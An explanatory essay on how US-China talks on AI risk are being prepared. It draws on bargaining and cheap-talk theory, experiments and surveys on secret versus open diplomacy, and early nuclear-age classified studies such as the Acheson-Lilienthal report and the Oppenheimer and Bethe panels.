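# Secret preparation and open process in starting US-China talks on AI risk

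## How talks between rivals begin

Rival governments sometimes negotiate limits on a technology that frightens both of them. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear weapons, and since 2024 the United States and China have talked, on and off, about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The public mostly sees the late stage, when delegations meet and leaders announce a result. Before that, somebody has to work out what the technology can do, what an outsider could detect and what the other government might accept. Somebody also has to decide whether to tell the legislature, allies or the companies that build the technology, or to keep the work within a small group at first.

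Governments have prepared for talks with rivals in very different ways, from secret studies by their own scientists to publicly announced conferences with the other side's scientists. The choice matters long afterwards, because people who took no part in the preparation will have to believe the facts behind an agreement and put up with its terms.

### What has to exist first

Negotiators need a shared account of the danger, some idea of what each side could check, an agreed agenda, and authority from their leaders.

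Two governments can share an account of the danger if they can name at least one event that both want to avoid, even if they don't fear the same things equally. American and Chinese concerns about AI overlap only partly. The American side tends to focus on hacking and on loss of control, meaning an AI system acting against the wishes of the people running it. The Chinese side thinks more about the stability of its regime and about making its own hardware, according to NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), a radio report on unofficial US-China meetings. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology who attends such meetings, told NPR that she hears "a sense of shared vulnerability" in them. That is a start, but officials need agreed definitions to write a text. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, says the two sides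 have yet to define which situations count as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour count as serious loss of control. It argues that they cannot coordinate on anything more complicated until they agree on these definitions.

Verification means checking that the other side is keeping an agreement. Negotiators need a rough idea early on of how they would do this, because a promise that nobody can check depends entirely on trust. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Reuters, 2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement in November 2026 that President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human taking part. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.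 This omission matters because, from outside, a strike ordered by software can look exactly like one ordered by an officer.

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up official talks, called the US-China AI dialogue, and an incident channel for alerting each other directly to serious AI incidents. The two sides named the subject differently. The White House said both would call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses only "AI". A bigger gap, which Berkowitz also noted, was that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The Chinese commentary proposed filling this gap with rules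 on how quickly a government must report, what it must share, and what follows if it fails to. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should take up next, Gilad Abiri suggested a different agenda item, the steps developers must complete before they release a system.

None of this can become a commitment without authority from leaders. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, told NPR that unofficial talks need some support from both governments to work and cannot make up for a lack of leadership. Leaders may also grant authority and narrow it in the same week. Trump agreed to the incident channel in September 2026 but said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay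 clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

These conditions can come in any order. With AI, authority came early, when the leaders agreed to hold a dialogue. A person on the Chinese side of the negotiations told 玉渊谭天 that the specific questions would have to wait until November because time had been so short. Officials who start this way have a mandate and a deadline, but only a few weeks to agree on what the danger is. Experts who meet unofficially have plenty of time to work on definitions but no power to adopt them.

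### The channels

Diplomats number some of these channels by their distance from government, with Track I the closest.

| Channel | What it is | What it produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Track I | Official talks between governments | Governments make commitments that others can hold them to. |
| Track 1.5 | Unofficial talks in which some serving officials take part | Officials learn, without committing themselves, which ideas the other side might accept. |
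| Track II | Unofficial talks between experts and former officials who do not speak for their governments | Participants produce ideas and recommendations that governments may take up or ignore. |
| Back channel | A secret official line between governments that bypasses their normal negotiators | Leaders find out whether a deal is possible and roughly what it would contain. |
| Classified study | A technical or policy study that people with security clearance do for one government, which withholds it from the public | One government gets a private assessment of what it could check and what it could afford to give up. |
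| Joint technical conference | An official meeting of experts from both sides to settle technical facts before political bargaining | The two sides get a common record of what they agree is technically true, and of what they still dispute. |

People also use "back channel" more loosely, as NPR does when it applies the term to Track II meetings through which governments float ideas. This obscures the fact that a professor at a Track II meeting speaks only for herself, unlike someone in a back channel in the strict sense, who speaks for a leader.

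An idea often passes through more than one channel. Sarah Beran, the top China official on President Joe Biden's National Security Council in 2022, told NPR that after military talks between the two countries broke off that year, the American side used unofficial Track II meetings to float ideas about how the talks might resume, at what level and on what topics. It then negotiated over those ideas through formal channels. The unofficial meetings let the American side test proposals with less at stake if they were rejected, while governments still made the decision.

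Unlike the other channels, the classified study involves only one government. A president can use it to learn what his own scientists believe, but the rival learns nothing from it unless someone later releases the findings or repeats them in talks. A joint technical conference addresses that problem, but it also lets the other side's experts question one's own.

### Three kinds of secrecy

A demand for "secret" or "open" talks can mean several things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

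Secrecy can mean hiding the fact that talks are taking place. Leaders want this when opponents at home or nervous allies might stop the talks before they produce anything, or when both sides want to be able to deny the talks if they fail. The US-China AI dialogue is not secret in this sense. The two governments announced it within about a day of each other, and both pointed to November 2026 for the next session.

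Secrecy may instead mean keeping the conversation private while everyone can know the date, the place and the delegations. Sacks told NPR that people in Track II meetings can discuss sensitive issues "more candidly" and feel no need to reach a consensus that would become public. Official talks have some of the same privacy. Governments usually release a summary afterwards, but each writes its own, and an outsider may notice a disagreement only by comparing the two.

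Participants in the talks can also leak technical knowledge. *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, distinguishes two kinds of leak. "Proliferation" means spreading information about how to build AI systems with more offensive or dual-use capability (dual-use meaning useful for both civilian and military purposes). "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means accidentally revealing how advanced a country's or a developer's systems already are. A scientist who explains how her laboratory trained a model to find flaws in software risks proliferation. If she reveals only that the model can find them, she has still disclosed a capability, and she may do so without giving any technical details, perhaps just by asking too well-informed a question. Both leaks are possible even when the participants are discussing safety and mean no harm.

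Confusing secrecy about meetings with secrecy about technical information leads to bad arguments for both secrecy and openness. The need to protect a model's design does not justify hiding that officials are meeting, because the date of a meeting reveals nothing about the design. Openness about the meeting also settles little. If a government published full minutes but withheld its test data, readers would know what the speakers said but could not judge whether they were right.

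### Confidentiality, legitimacy and technical credibility

Confidentiality is how well a process keeps information from people the participants have not chosen to tell. It can apply to any of the kinds of secrecy above, and a process may be highly confidential in one respect and not at all in another.

Legitimacy is the acceptance of a process or agreement by those it affects, including legislatures, allies, companies and the public. Legal authority is narrower. A president may be legally entitled to make a promise, but the legislature may still refuse to fund it, or the companies whose work it restricts may fight it.

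Technical credibility is how much the other side and independent experts believe a technical claim. Between rivals, even a true claim can easily have very little credibility, because each side has reasons to exaggerate some dangers and play down others.

Strengthening one of these can weaken another. Suppose American officials want to convince Chinese officials that a new frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, can break into the software that runs power stations. If they simply say so, they give away little, but the Chinese officials may suspect a trick to slow down Chinese companies. That suspicion would seem plausible to them, since NPR reported that in September 2026 Beijing was already accusing Washington of using a "Cold War playbook" to hold Chinese AI down. The Americans could hand over the records of the evaluation, the structured test in which the model broke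 in. That would make the claim much easier to believe, but it would also show Beijing how good the model is and perhaps how to repeat the attack. Doing this without telling Congress or the company that owns the model would also reduce the effort's legitimacy.

Governments can sometimes give outside experts something to examine without revealing many secrets. For example, two governments could agree on a test method and publish it while each keeps its own results private. How far such arrangements can go depends on the technology.

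### Why AI is a hard case

During the Cold War, governments owned the nuclear weapons and employed or paid most of the people who understood them. But private companies hold most of the expertise on frontier AI. They train the models, run many of the tests and keep the records. The Straits Times reported that Bessent said in November 2026 he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. Much of that knowledge belongs to firms. A government has to learn it from them before discussing it with another country, and has to be able to make them comply with any promises it makes about it.

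The companies also compete with their counterparts in the other country, so talks about safety soon run into questions of trade. NPR reported that in the weeks before the September 2026 summit, the Trump administration threatened sanctions and accused Chinese firms of stealing intellectual property by "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. American AI companies called that month for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced systems, but the proposal was poorly received in China. Beran told NPR that each side fears "being held back". Chinese officials therefore have no easy way to tell a company's honest warning from a commercial manoeuvre.

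The other difficulty is that AI models' capabilities change within months. An evaluation describes one version of one model, and the developer may replace that version before a government has finished clearing the report for a foreign audience. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November 2026; experts who began a technical study at the first meeting could easily have been describing superseded models by the third. Older ways of preparing for talks take longer than that. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who takes part in Track II talks on military AI, told NPR that "years of quiet dialogue" lay behind the two countries' 2024 agreement on AI and nuclear weapons. As a participant, he has reason to think such meetings mattered. But that agreement's subject was also unusually well suited to slow preparation, because the question of whether a human or a machine decides to use a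 nuclear weapon stays the same whichever model is current. An agreement that depended on a particular test score, or on a list of dangerous models, would need revising much sooner.

### Official US-China contacts on AI, May 2024 to November 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 officials held an AI dialogue that China's commerce ministry described as the first within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September 2026. That meeting launched the US-China AI dialogue, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), and the two governments also announced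 the incident channel. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and Bessent reported their understanding on military AI the next day.

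## What theory and experiments say about private and public talks

When Bessent described the leaders' understanding on military AI in November 2026, Chinese officials, members of Congress, allied governments and American AI companies could all read the same words. He might have described it differently to each of them alone. Economists and political scientists have built models of when a second audience makes a speaker more or less honest. A few researchers have also studied the question using archives, laboratory experiments and surveys.

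### One speaker and two audiences

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, by the economists Farrell and Gibbons (1989), gives the simplest model. "Cheap talk" means statements that take no effort to make, carry no penalty, bind nobody and can't be checked by the listener. Much early diplomacy is like this. For example, an official can say "we would accept inspections" without penalty and take it back the next day.

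In the model, a speaker knows which of two states of the world holds, but two listeners don't. Each listener chooses between two actions, one of which is better for her in state 1 and the other in state 2. The speaker cares what both listeners do. The paper's examples are mostly about firms and politicians, but the model also fits a government that faces a rival abroad and politicians at home who oppose concessions to that rival.

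Suppose the government has privately decided whether it would accept limits on its own weapons. In state 1 it is willing, and in state 2 it is not. The rival will prepare for serious negotiations if it believes the government is willing, and otherwise will carry on as before. The hawks will campaign against the talks if they believe the government is willing, and otherwise will leave the government alone.

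The government gains v1 with the rival in state 1, and v2 in state 2, if the rival believes the truth rather than the lie. The matching gains with the hawks are w1 and w2. A negative value means the government does better with that listener by lying.

When the government talks to the rival alone, it has no reason to lie as long as v1 and v2 are both at least zero. If v2 were negative, it would claim to be willing in both states, and a sensible rival would learn nothing from that. The same test applies to private talks with the hawks, using w1 and w2. In public, both listeners hear the same statement, so the government has to add up the effects, and it will be honest if v1 + w1 and v2 + w2 are both at least zero.

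Here are three cases with made-up numbers:

| Case | Rival (v1, v2) | Hawks (w1, w2) | Public totals | Where the government is honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3, 1 | −2, 2 | 1, 3 | In private with the rival, and in public |
| B | 3, 1 | −5, 2 | −2, 3 | Only in private with the rival |
| C | 3, −1 | −2, 2 | 1, 1 | Only in public |

In case A, the government would always tell the hawks in private that it was holding firm, because admitting that it is willing would lower its payoff by 2. The hawks would therefore ignore what it said. In public, the same lie would still avoid that loss with the hawks but would lose 3 with the rival, so the government tells the truth and the hawks learn it too. Farrell and Gibbons call this "one-sided discipline".

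Case B is the same except that the hawks can now hurt the government by 5. The government would still tell the rival the truth in private. But in public it would claim to be firm even when it was willing, since it would lose 3 but save 5. The rival can work this out, so it no longer learns anything from public statements. Farrell and Gibbons call this "subversion" and give treaty negotiations as an example. They write that requiring negotiators to make every statement in public might leave "only vacuous posturing".

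In case C, the government gains a little by letting the rival think it is willing when it isn't, perhaps because the rival slows its own programme while waiting. In private, it would always tell the rival "willing" and the hawks "firm", so neither would believe it. In public, it has to give both the same message. If it is really firm, pretending to be willing gains 1 with the rival and loses 2 with the hawks. If it is really willing, pretending to be firm gains 2 with the hawks and loses 3 with the rival. The loss with one audience therefore deters the government from lying to the other, an effect the paper terms "mutual discipline".

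So whether private talk is more honest depends on the case. Cases A and B call for opposite advice, yet they differ by only one number, which nobody could measure precisely. Case C weakens the assumption that diplomacy needs privacy, because a government known for telling everyone what they want to hear may be believed only when it speaks publicly.

In this model, a speaker who would be honest with each listener in private can also be honest in public, because two values that are at least zero can't add up to less than zero. This result depends on having only two states. In a master's thesis, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) gave the speaker three possible types and found cases where the speaker could inform the listeners in private but no public statement was credible.

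A government that could be honest in public may also prefer to say nothing. Suppose that in case C, without any news, the rival assumes the government is willing while the hawks assume it is firm. Silence then earns the government 3 when it is willing and 2 when it is firm, compared with 1 for honesty in either state. Farrell and Gibbons illustrate this with a boss who won't tell two employees which of them will get a promotion, because both will stay as long as they don't know. Such a government would keep its statements vague on purpose, and both the rival and the hawks would know less than they could.

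A laboratory experiment in Battaglini and Makarov's *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* supports the basic idea. Participants played a game of this kind. Speakers shared more information when honest talk was an equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour that nobody gains by leaving) than when the only equilibrium was meaningless talk. Adding a second audience changed communication between the speaker and the first audience.

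The model leaves out two things that matter a lot between governments. The first is reputation, since officials who will meet again in a few months have a reason not to get caught lying. The second is what a listener should infer from the choice of a private meeting. A Chinese official who hears a warning in private might reasonably wonder why the Americans won't repeat it in public, and Farrell and Gibbons leave that problem for later work. The analysis also applies only to claims that listeners can't check. If the rival's experts can test a claim themselves, it matters much less whether the speaker had a motive to lie.

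### Negotiators and the people at home

The hawks in the worked example can only react, but people at home can often block the agreement too. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a "two-level game" in which a leader bargains with a foreign government and, at the same time, with legislators, parties and interest groups at home. The leader needs these domestic groups to ratify any agreement, either by a formal vote or informally, as when a firm decides whether to cooperate.

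Putnam calls the set of agreements that would pass at home a country's "win-set", and a deal is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap. Suppose two governments are bargaining over the number of inspections a year. One country's legislature will accept any deal with at least 6, and the other's leadership will accept any deal with at most 10, so any number from 6 to 10 would work. If hawks in the legislature raise its minimum to 12, no deal is possible, even if both negotiators would sign for 8.

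A small win-set can also help a negotiator, because one who can truthfully say "my legislature will never pass that" may get better terms. This gives every negotiator a reason to exaggerate the opposition at home, and private contacts can help the other side find out how real it is. But secrecy only delays the bargaining at home, and a leader who postpones it may discover too late that the deal falls outside the win-set. The examples in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* include the Panama Canal and Versailles treaties, so the logic isn't limited to arms inspections.

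Stasavage (2004), in *Open-Door or Closed-Door?*, modelled a representative who bargains for constituents who can't be sure that he shares their interests. If they can watch him, he has a reason to prove his loyalty by taking a hard line, even when a compromise would serve them better. Secrecy, however, takes away one way of holding him to account. Stasavage found support for the model in eighteenth-century disputes over whether parliaments should debate in public, and in a more recent dispute over opening up the European Union's Council of Ministers. Fingleton and Raith's model, in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, similarly shows that when negotiators want to look skilled, open doors make the less skilled ones bargain more aggressively.

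Under other assumptions, openness can strengthen a negotiator's position. In *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*, constituents who can watch the talks can also end them after the two sides fail to agree on an offer. This makes the other side less likely to reject offers, so a negotiator with an impatient public can demand more. A US administration might gain from openness if Beijing feared that Congress would end the talks, but lose if its own officials spent the sessions showing Congress how tough they were. Both could easily happen in the same negotiation.

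Secrecy also affects who benefits from a deal. Malis and Smith (2021) modelled bargaining in which a leader's domestic challenger can see whether a diplomatic visit takes place but not what the two governments say to each other. In the model, this secrecy makes it possible to trade favours, and the trades always benefit the foreign power. *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, by Agranov and Tergiman, reports a laboratory experiment in which competing bargainers used private messages to strike backroom deals. When the experimenters required all messages to be public, the outcomes were more equal. Suspicion of secret talks is therefore reasonable even where secrecy makes agreement easier, because the agreement may leave people outside the room worse off.

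### How much openness a deal needs

Even negotiators who are completely honest with each other and have full support at home can be unable to agree on inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this with a model in which one country might arm in secret and another wants to detect this.

The first step is to work out how good the monitoring has to be. Suppose that a country that cheats has a 20% chance of completing a new weapon in a given period, that the weapon would be worth 30 to it, and that the attempt costs 1. Its expected gain is 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5. The other side can take away a reward worth 10 if it detects the attempt, or if the finished weapon gives the cheat away. If p is the chance of detecting an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, the cheat loses the reward with probability 0.2 + 0.8p. Cheating doesn't pay as long as 10 × (0.2 + 0.8p) is at least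 5, so p has to be at least 0.375. If the chance of completing the weapon rises to 25%, p has to be at least 0.53. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the discounting of future gains.)

If a government's own spies and satellites already provide that much detection, it can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the other country has to open up, by admitting inspectors or handing over information. But an inspector who visits a base to look for banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. Beyond some level of openness, the monitoring country learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal.

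A deal with inspections is therefore possible only if deterring cheating requires no more transparency than the inspected country can safely allow. When both countries could arm, each must meet this condition, and Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold.

They also show that if inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With good enough monitoring, neither side would be militarily worse off than without a deal, and both would save the cost of an arms race. So in this model, the basic obstacle is the difficulty of separating the evidence that would overcome distrust from other secrets, rather than distrust itself.

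The problem's severity depends on the technology and the country. It is worse when the banned activity is small, quick to carry out or similar to civilian work, and when it takes place next to other secrets. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar importance, because warships are large and look nothing like civilian products. AI training seems closer to the cyber case, since it can use the same chips and buildings as ordinary commercial computing.

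The paper's evidence comes from case studies of Iraq between 1990 and 2003, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers in the Cold War. It argues that Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspectors because it thought the United States would use what they learned to overthrow it, not because it still had banned weapons. The paper estimates that these three contests accounted for nearly two-fifths of the world's arming over the last 200 years, but that figure doesn't show how much of the arming a better solution to the inspection problem would have prevented.

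Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that arms control is controversial at home only because of this trade-off. They say hawks object because the other side refuses inspections strict enough to satisfy them. I give this claim less weight than the rest of the argument, since a politician may oppose a deal for reasons unrelated to detection, such as a wish to stay ahead. But it suggests a use for early technical work. If a government can find a way to check compliance that reveals less, it may win over some of its critics as well as the rival.

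### Evidence from the Berlin Crisis

Many political scientists expect public threats to be more credible than private ones, because a leader who backs down from a public threat will lose political support at home. Katagiri and Min (2018) tested this in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, using more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963, when the Soviet Union tried to force the Western allies out of West Berlin.

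According to an April 2018 draft, Katagiri and Min used 3,977 State Department documents as a record of what Soviet and East German officials told Americans in private, and 10,715 American translations of broadcasts and press releases as a record of what they said in public. Another 3,726 documents came from the White House. The researchers cut the documents into passages of about 300 words and read about 1,900 of them by hand, marking whether each one conveyed Soviet willingness to use force over Berlin. They trained a statistical model on these passages and used it to classify the rest. They also counted 91 hostile acts from newspaper reports, most of them cases of soldiers stopping or delaying military convoys. They compared the private statements, public statements and hostile acts week by week with signs of worry in the White House papers.

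Actions had the largest effect, followed by private statements and then public ones. In the draft's estimates for senior Soviet officials, one more hostile act eventually raised the number of White House passages expressing worry by 12 to 15% of the weekly average, and one more private threat raised it by 5 to 8%. The estimate for a public threat was 2 to 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. Katagiri and Min think public statements had so little effect because there were many of them, aimed at several audiences at once, and American officials struggled to pick out the ones meant for them.

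Some of the advantage of private messages may also come from how the records were selected. An American diplomat had already decided that each private conversation was worth a cable to Washington, whereas the monitoring service collected public statements in bulk. The researchers repeated the analysis using only senior officials' statements, which helps, but it doesn't remove the effect of the diplomat's choice of what to report.

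The result also doesn't carry over easily to technical talks between the United States and China. The Soviet messages were about intentions, which an American official could only guess at, but a claim that an AI model can break into a power station's software is about a capability, which a skilled team with access to the model can test. The study measured how worried the White House was, not whether the worry was justified, so it doesn't show whether private messages left officials better informed. It also has no evidence on how Chinese officials read American messages.

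### What Americans think of secrecy

Private talks may persuade the rival but still fail at home if voters resent the secrecy. Myrick (2020), in *Why So Secretive?*, measured this resentment in three survey experiments in November 2018, each with about 1,000 American adults. The experiments were about covert action, not negotiation. Respondents read about two foreign crises, one involving a dictator and the other a civil war. In one story the US government told the public about its operation, and in the other it kept it secret. Respondents rated their approval from 1 to 7, then rated it again after learning whether the operation had worked.

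Before respondents knew the outcome, secrecy lowered approval by 0.60, 0.57 and 0.89 points in the three experiments. After they knew it, the penalty fell to 0.16, 0.29 and 0.55 points. Success raised approval by about 1.2 points in each experiment. The penalties were largest in the third experiment, where respondents in the secret condition read that military experts agreed secrecy would not affect the result. Myrick concluded that Americans have only a weak preference for transparency and care much more about outcomes.

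In a later experiment, described in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, Myrick (2023) asked American adults about secrecy in negotiating security and economic agreements and gave them different justifications for it. They generally disliked secret negotiations, but were more accepting when secrecy protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely, and less accepting when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. This is a problem for a government in case B of the worked example, because its real reason for talking in private is that the hawks would punish it for talking in public.

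These surveys don't cover the people whose consent an AI agreement would need most, such as legislators, company executives and Chinese officials. They also told respondents clearly whether the dictator fell. The public may never learn whether talks on AI risk succeeded, because people can't see an accident that the two governments prevented. If so, the larger penalties measured before respondents knew the outcome may be the better guide.

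## Classified government studies

A government that hasn't decided what to tell its rival, or its own public, can ask a few experts to study the problem in secret. American officials did this repeatedly in the early nuclear age. Declassified papers show who took part in some of these studies, what they concluded, and how officials used or ignored the results.

### How a classified study works

A president, a department head or a body such as the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, sets the questions for a classified study. The wording of these questions limits what the study group can find. In 1958 James Killian, President Dwight Eisenhower's science adviser, chaired a secret study of a possible ban on rocket tests. The papers in Lay's *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (1958) show that the group did not consider whether inspectors could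 enforce a ban by visiting missile factories or launch sites, because it thought this was outside its competence. Its directive also excluded the military effects of a ban, so Council members needed other sources to judge whether a ban was a good idea.

The sponsor then picks members who hold security clearances or can get them. Many come from the agencies under review, because those agencies employ most of the people with clearances. Members can see weapons designs, test records and intelligence estimates that no outsider can. They can also question witnesses and promise them anonymity.

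At the end of a classified study, the study team gives the sponsor a written report, or a spoken one if the sponsor is worried about leaks. The sponsor decides who else receives it. Only those people can challenge the report, and they may have just a few days to respond and may have their own interests to protect.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report and the Baruch Plan

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) is a history of efforts to control atomic energy up to 1951. It reports that scientists and officials started looking for ways to do this in 1944, before anyone had exploded a bomb. In January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to propose controls, and the United States needed a position. The State Department gave the job of drafting one to a committee under Dean Acheson, the department's second-ranking official. A small board of consultants did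 most of the work under David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity authority. The board included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb.

The board met in private for about two months and proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and operate the dangerous plants, leaving only safer work to individual countries. It had first considered letting countries run their own nuclear industries, with inspectors checking that nobody was making bombs. But a plant making fuel for power stations could also make material for weapons, so inspectors would have had to judge a government's intentions inside a plant it was entitled to run. The board's proposal would make violations easier to identify, because any country that mined uranium or ran a dangerous plant on its own would be breaking the rules.

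A great deal depended on where the board drew the line between safe and dangerous work. In *Early International Nuclear Controls*, a lecture on this period, Sokolski (2025) asks how the board's idea of the next nuclear war influenced where it drew that line, and how sound that idea was. In early 1946, hardly anyone without a security clearance could have tried to answer these questions.

The State Department published the report in March, within weeks of its completion. President Harry Truman then gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier who had not worked on the report. Baruch kept the international authority but added punishments for violators and insisted that no great power should be able to veto them. He presented this version to the UN commission in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

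Privacy helped the board most at the start. Oppenheimer could use secret facts to explain the physics to colleagues who were not physicists, and the members could give up on relying on inspection alone without defending a change of mind in public. Publication let people outside the government examine the reasoning and see exactly what Baruch had changed. But it also committed the United States to a detailed plan before anyone had found out what Moscow might accept.

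Baruch's appointment as negotiator moved the argument from how to make violations visible to how to punish them, and the Soviet Union was very unlikely to give way on the veto. But it might have rejected the original plan too. That plan would have put foreign managers in charge of Soviet mines and factories, which was far more openness than Stalin's government allowed in anything else, while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified period.

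### The Panel of Consultants on Disarmament

By April 1952 Acheson was Secretary of State, the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, and the United States was preparing to test a far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Acheson appointed five consultants to advise him on disarmament. Oppenheimer chaired the panel, and the other members were Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war; Allen Dulles, deputy director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA); and two former State Department officials, John Dickey and Joseph Johnson. McGeorge Bundy, a young Harvard political scientist, was its secretary.

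The State Department announced that the panel existed but kept its discussions secret. It also followed them closely. The department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) list nine of its officials at a session in May, including Paul Nitze, its head of policy planning, who later made the main argument against the panel's first proposal.

The minutes sent with Bundy's *Letter to Mr. Allen W. Dulles from McGeorge Bundy* (1952) show unusually clearly how experts thought in private. Bundy left out the witnesses' names to protect them. He warned Dulles that the minutes made the members' positions look firmer than they were, and that the August meetings would "start from scratch". The panel did not try to reach conclusions at the June session. One member wondered, without committing himself, whether atomic weapons might be the only thing preventing a major war.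 Others answered that America's industrial strength had deterred the Soviet Union more than its bombs had, and would continue to deter it if both sides gave up their stockpiles.

The panel also reconsidered how thorough inspection had to be. Five years earlier, experts had assumed that a handful of hidden bombs would make any disarmament agreement worthless, because two or three might decide a war. According to the minutes, no responsible American military leader still believed this by 1952. So inspectors would only have to find a secret programme big enough for a successful surprise attack, not every bomb.

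Two technical witnesses thought a few hundred inspectors could do this if they could go anywhere once they had shown cause, visit declared arms plants at any time, and get answers from the supervisors there. The inspectors would not need to talk to ordinary Soviet citizens, which a specialist on the Soviet Union told the panel was what Moscow feared most. The estimate assumed that a much larger examination of Soviet industry would come first, which might have been just as hard for Moscow to accept. Still, the approach was new and less intrusive than the plan the United States was then defending at the UN, but it stayed in confidential minutes, where no outside engineer or Soviet diplomat could respond to it.

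The panel's most urgent proposal was to postpone the first hydrogen bomb test, due on 1 November 1952, and seek an agreement that neither side would test such a bomb. The panel argued that an American success would prove the weapon possible and push the Soviet Union to build one too, and that the United States and its allies had more large targets to lose. It also thought that the new president, who would be elected days after the test, ought to have a say in it. Each side could detect the other's tests from outside its borders, so a ban would not need inspectors.

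Nitze replied that the Soviet Union could use the pause to catch up and then test anyway, and that outside detection might not always work. The panel's witnesses had disagreed in June. The specialist on the Soviet Union expected Moscow to pursue the weapon in any case and so saw no reason to delay, while a scientist thought an American success would spur Moscow on.

Officials then gave much thought to whether the panel should put anything on paper. Kitchen (1952), a note from Acheson's office dated 5 September, records that the members wondered whether to make a report at all, because a persistent journalist might get hold of it. Acheson invited Oppenheimer and Dickey to lunch at his farm but would not keep any document there overnight. He wanted his staff to consider whether an oral report would be better than a written one. He also arranged to hear from Nitze and two other officials, the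 day before the lunch, why a standstill "would not be good".

His department also saw a danger in the other direction, that it would appear to be suppressing the panel's work. The warning is in a paper from around the same time, which the official record prints just before Lay's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic Weapons* (1952).

The government had no need to suppress anything, because so few people knew what the panel had proposed. Acheson and the Secretary of Defense, Robert Lovett, dismissed the idea of postponing the test at an NSC meeting in October, and Lovett suggested destroying the papers. Truman never saw the proposal. The test went ahead on 1 November and destroyed an island. The Defense Department didn't want to announce it. According to the National Security Council's *Psychological Exploitation of Certain Thermonuclear Developments* (1952), the Secretary of Defense thought an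 announcement might make it harder to investigate and punish leaks. The government told the public in a single 20-word sentence, which Time called "cryptic", that the tests had included research on thermonuclear weapons.

The panel's final report, in January 1953, predicted that both countries would soon have thousands of weapons and that the American lead would stop mattering once the Soviet Union had enough to destroy American cities. Its first recommendation was that the government tell the public more. Eisenhower, who took office that month, liked this idea, which led to plans for a public information campaign called Operation Candor and contributed to his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the UN in December. But he treated candour as a goal in itself, whereas the panel had meant it as a step towards limiting weapons.

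The report stayed secret, so Oppenheimer had to spread its ideas himself. He gave an off-the-record talk in February and published an article in *Foreign Affairs* in July. "Atomic Weapons and American Policy" (Oppenheimer, 1953) argued that secrecy was making policy worse, and called for frankness with citizens, closer work with allies and better defences.

Publishing the case for postponement would probably not have stopped the test. Most of the officials with any power over it wanted it, and many Americans would have seen a delay as a gift to Stalin. Secrecy did more harm by keeping everyone outside a small circle from working on the disagreement between Nitze and the panel. Part of that disagreement was technical, about how reliably one country could detect another's tests from a distance and how long that would remain true. University scientists could have spent the next few years studying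 this. The panel's five members had probably made great progress in educating themselves, as Oppenheimer told a State Department colleague in September 1952, but the education was limited to them.

### The Bethe panel

The NSC returned to the question of detecting tests in January 1958, when it asked for a study of a ban on all nuclear tests. According to the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Transmittal of Report* (1958), the council wanted to know what the United States would lose by stopping tests, what the Soviet Union would lose by stopping on the same dates, and whether anyone could monitor such a ban.

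Hans Bethe, a physicist at Cornell University, chaired the working group. The nine other members came from the two American weapons laboratories, the Air Force, the Defense Department, the CIA, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which made the country's nuclear weapons. Several of their employers had strong reasons to want testing to continue. The group was therefore unlikely to be too optimistic about a ban, which gave its more hopeful findings extra weight inside the government.

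In late March, the group reported to the National Security Council that a practical system could detect and identify all Soviet and Chinese tests except some small underground ones. The system would need about 70 stations inside the two countries, some flights over their territory, and teams with a right of immediate access to suspicious sites. It would take about two years to become fully operational.

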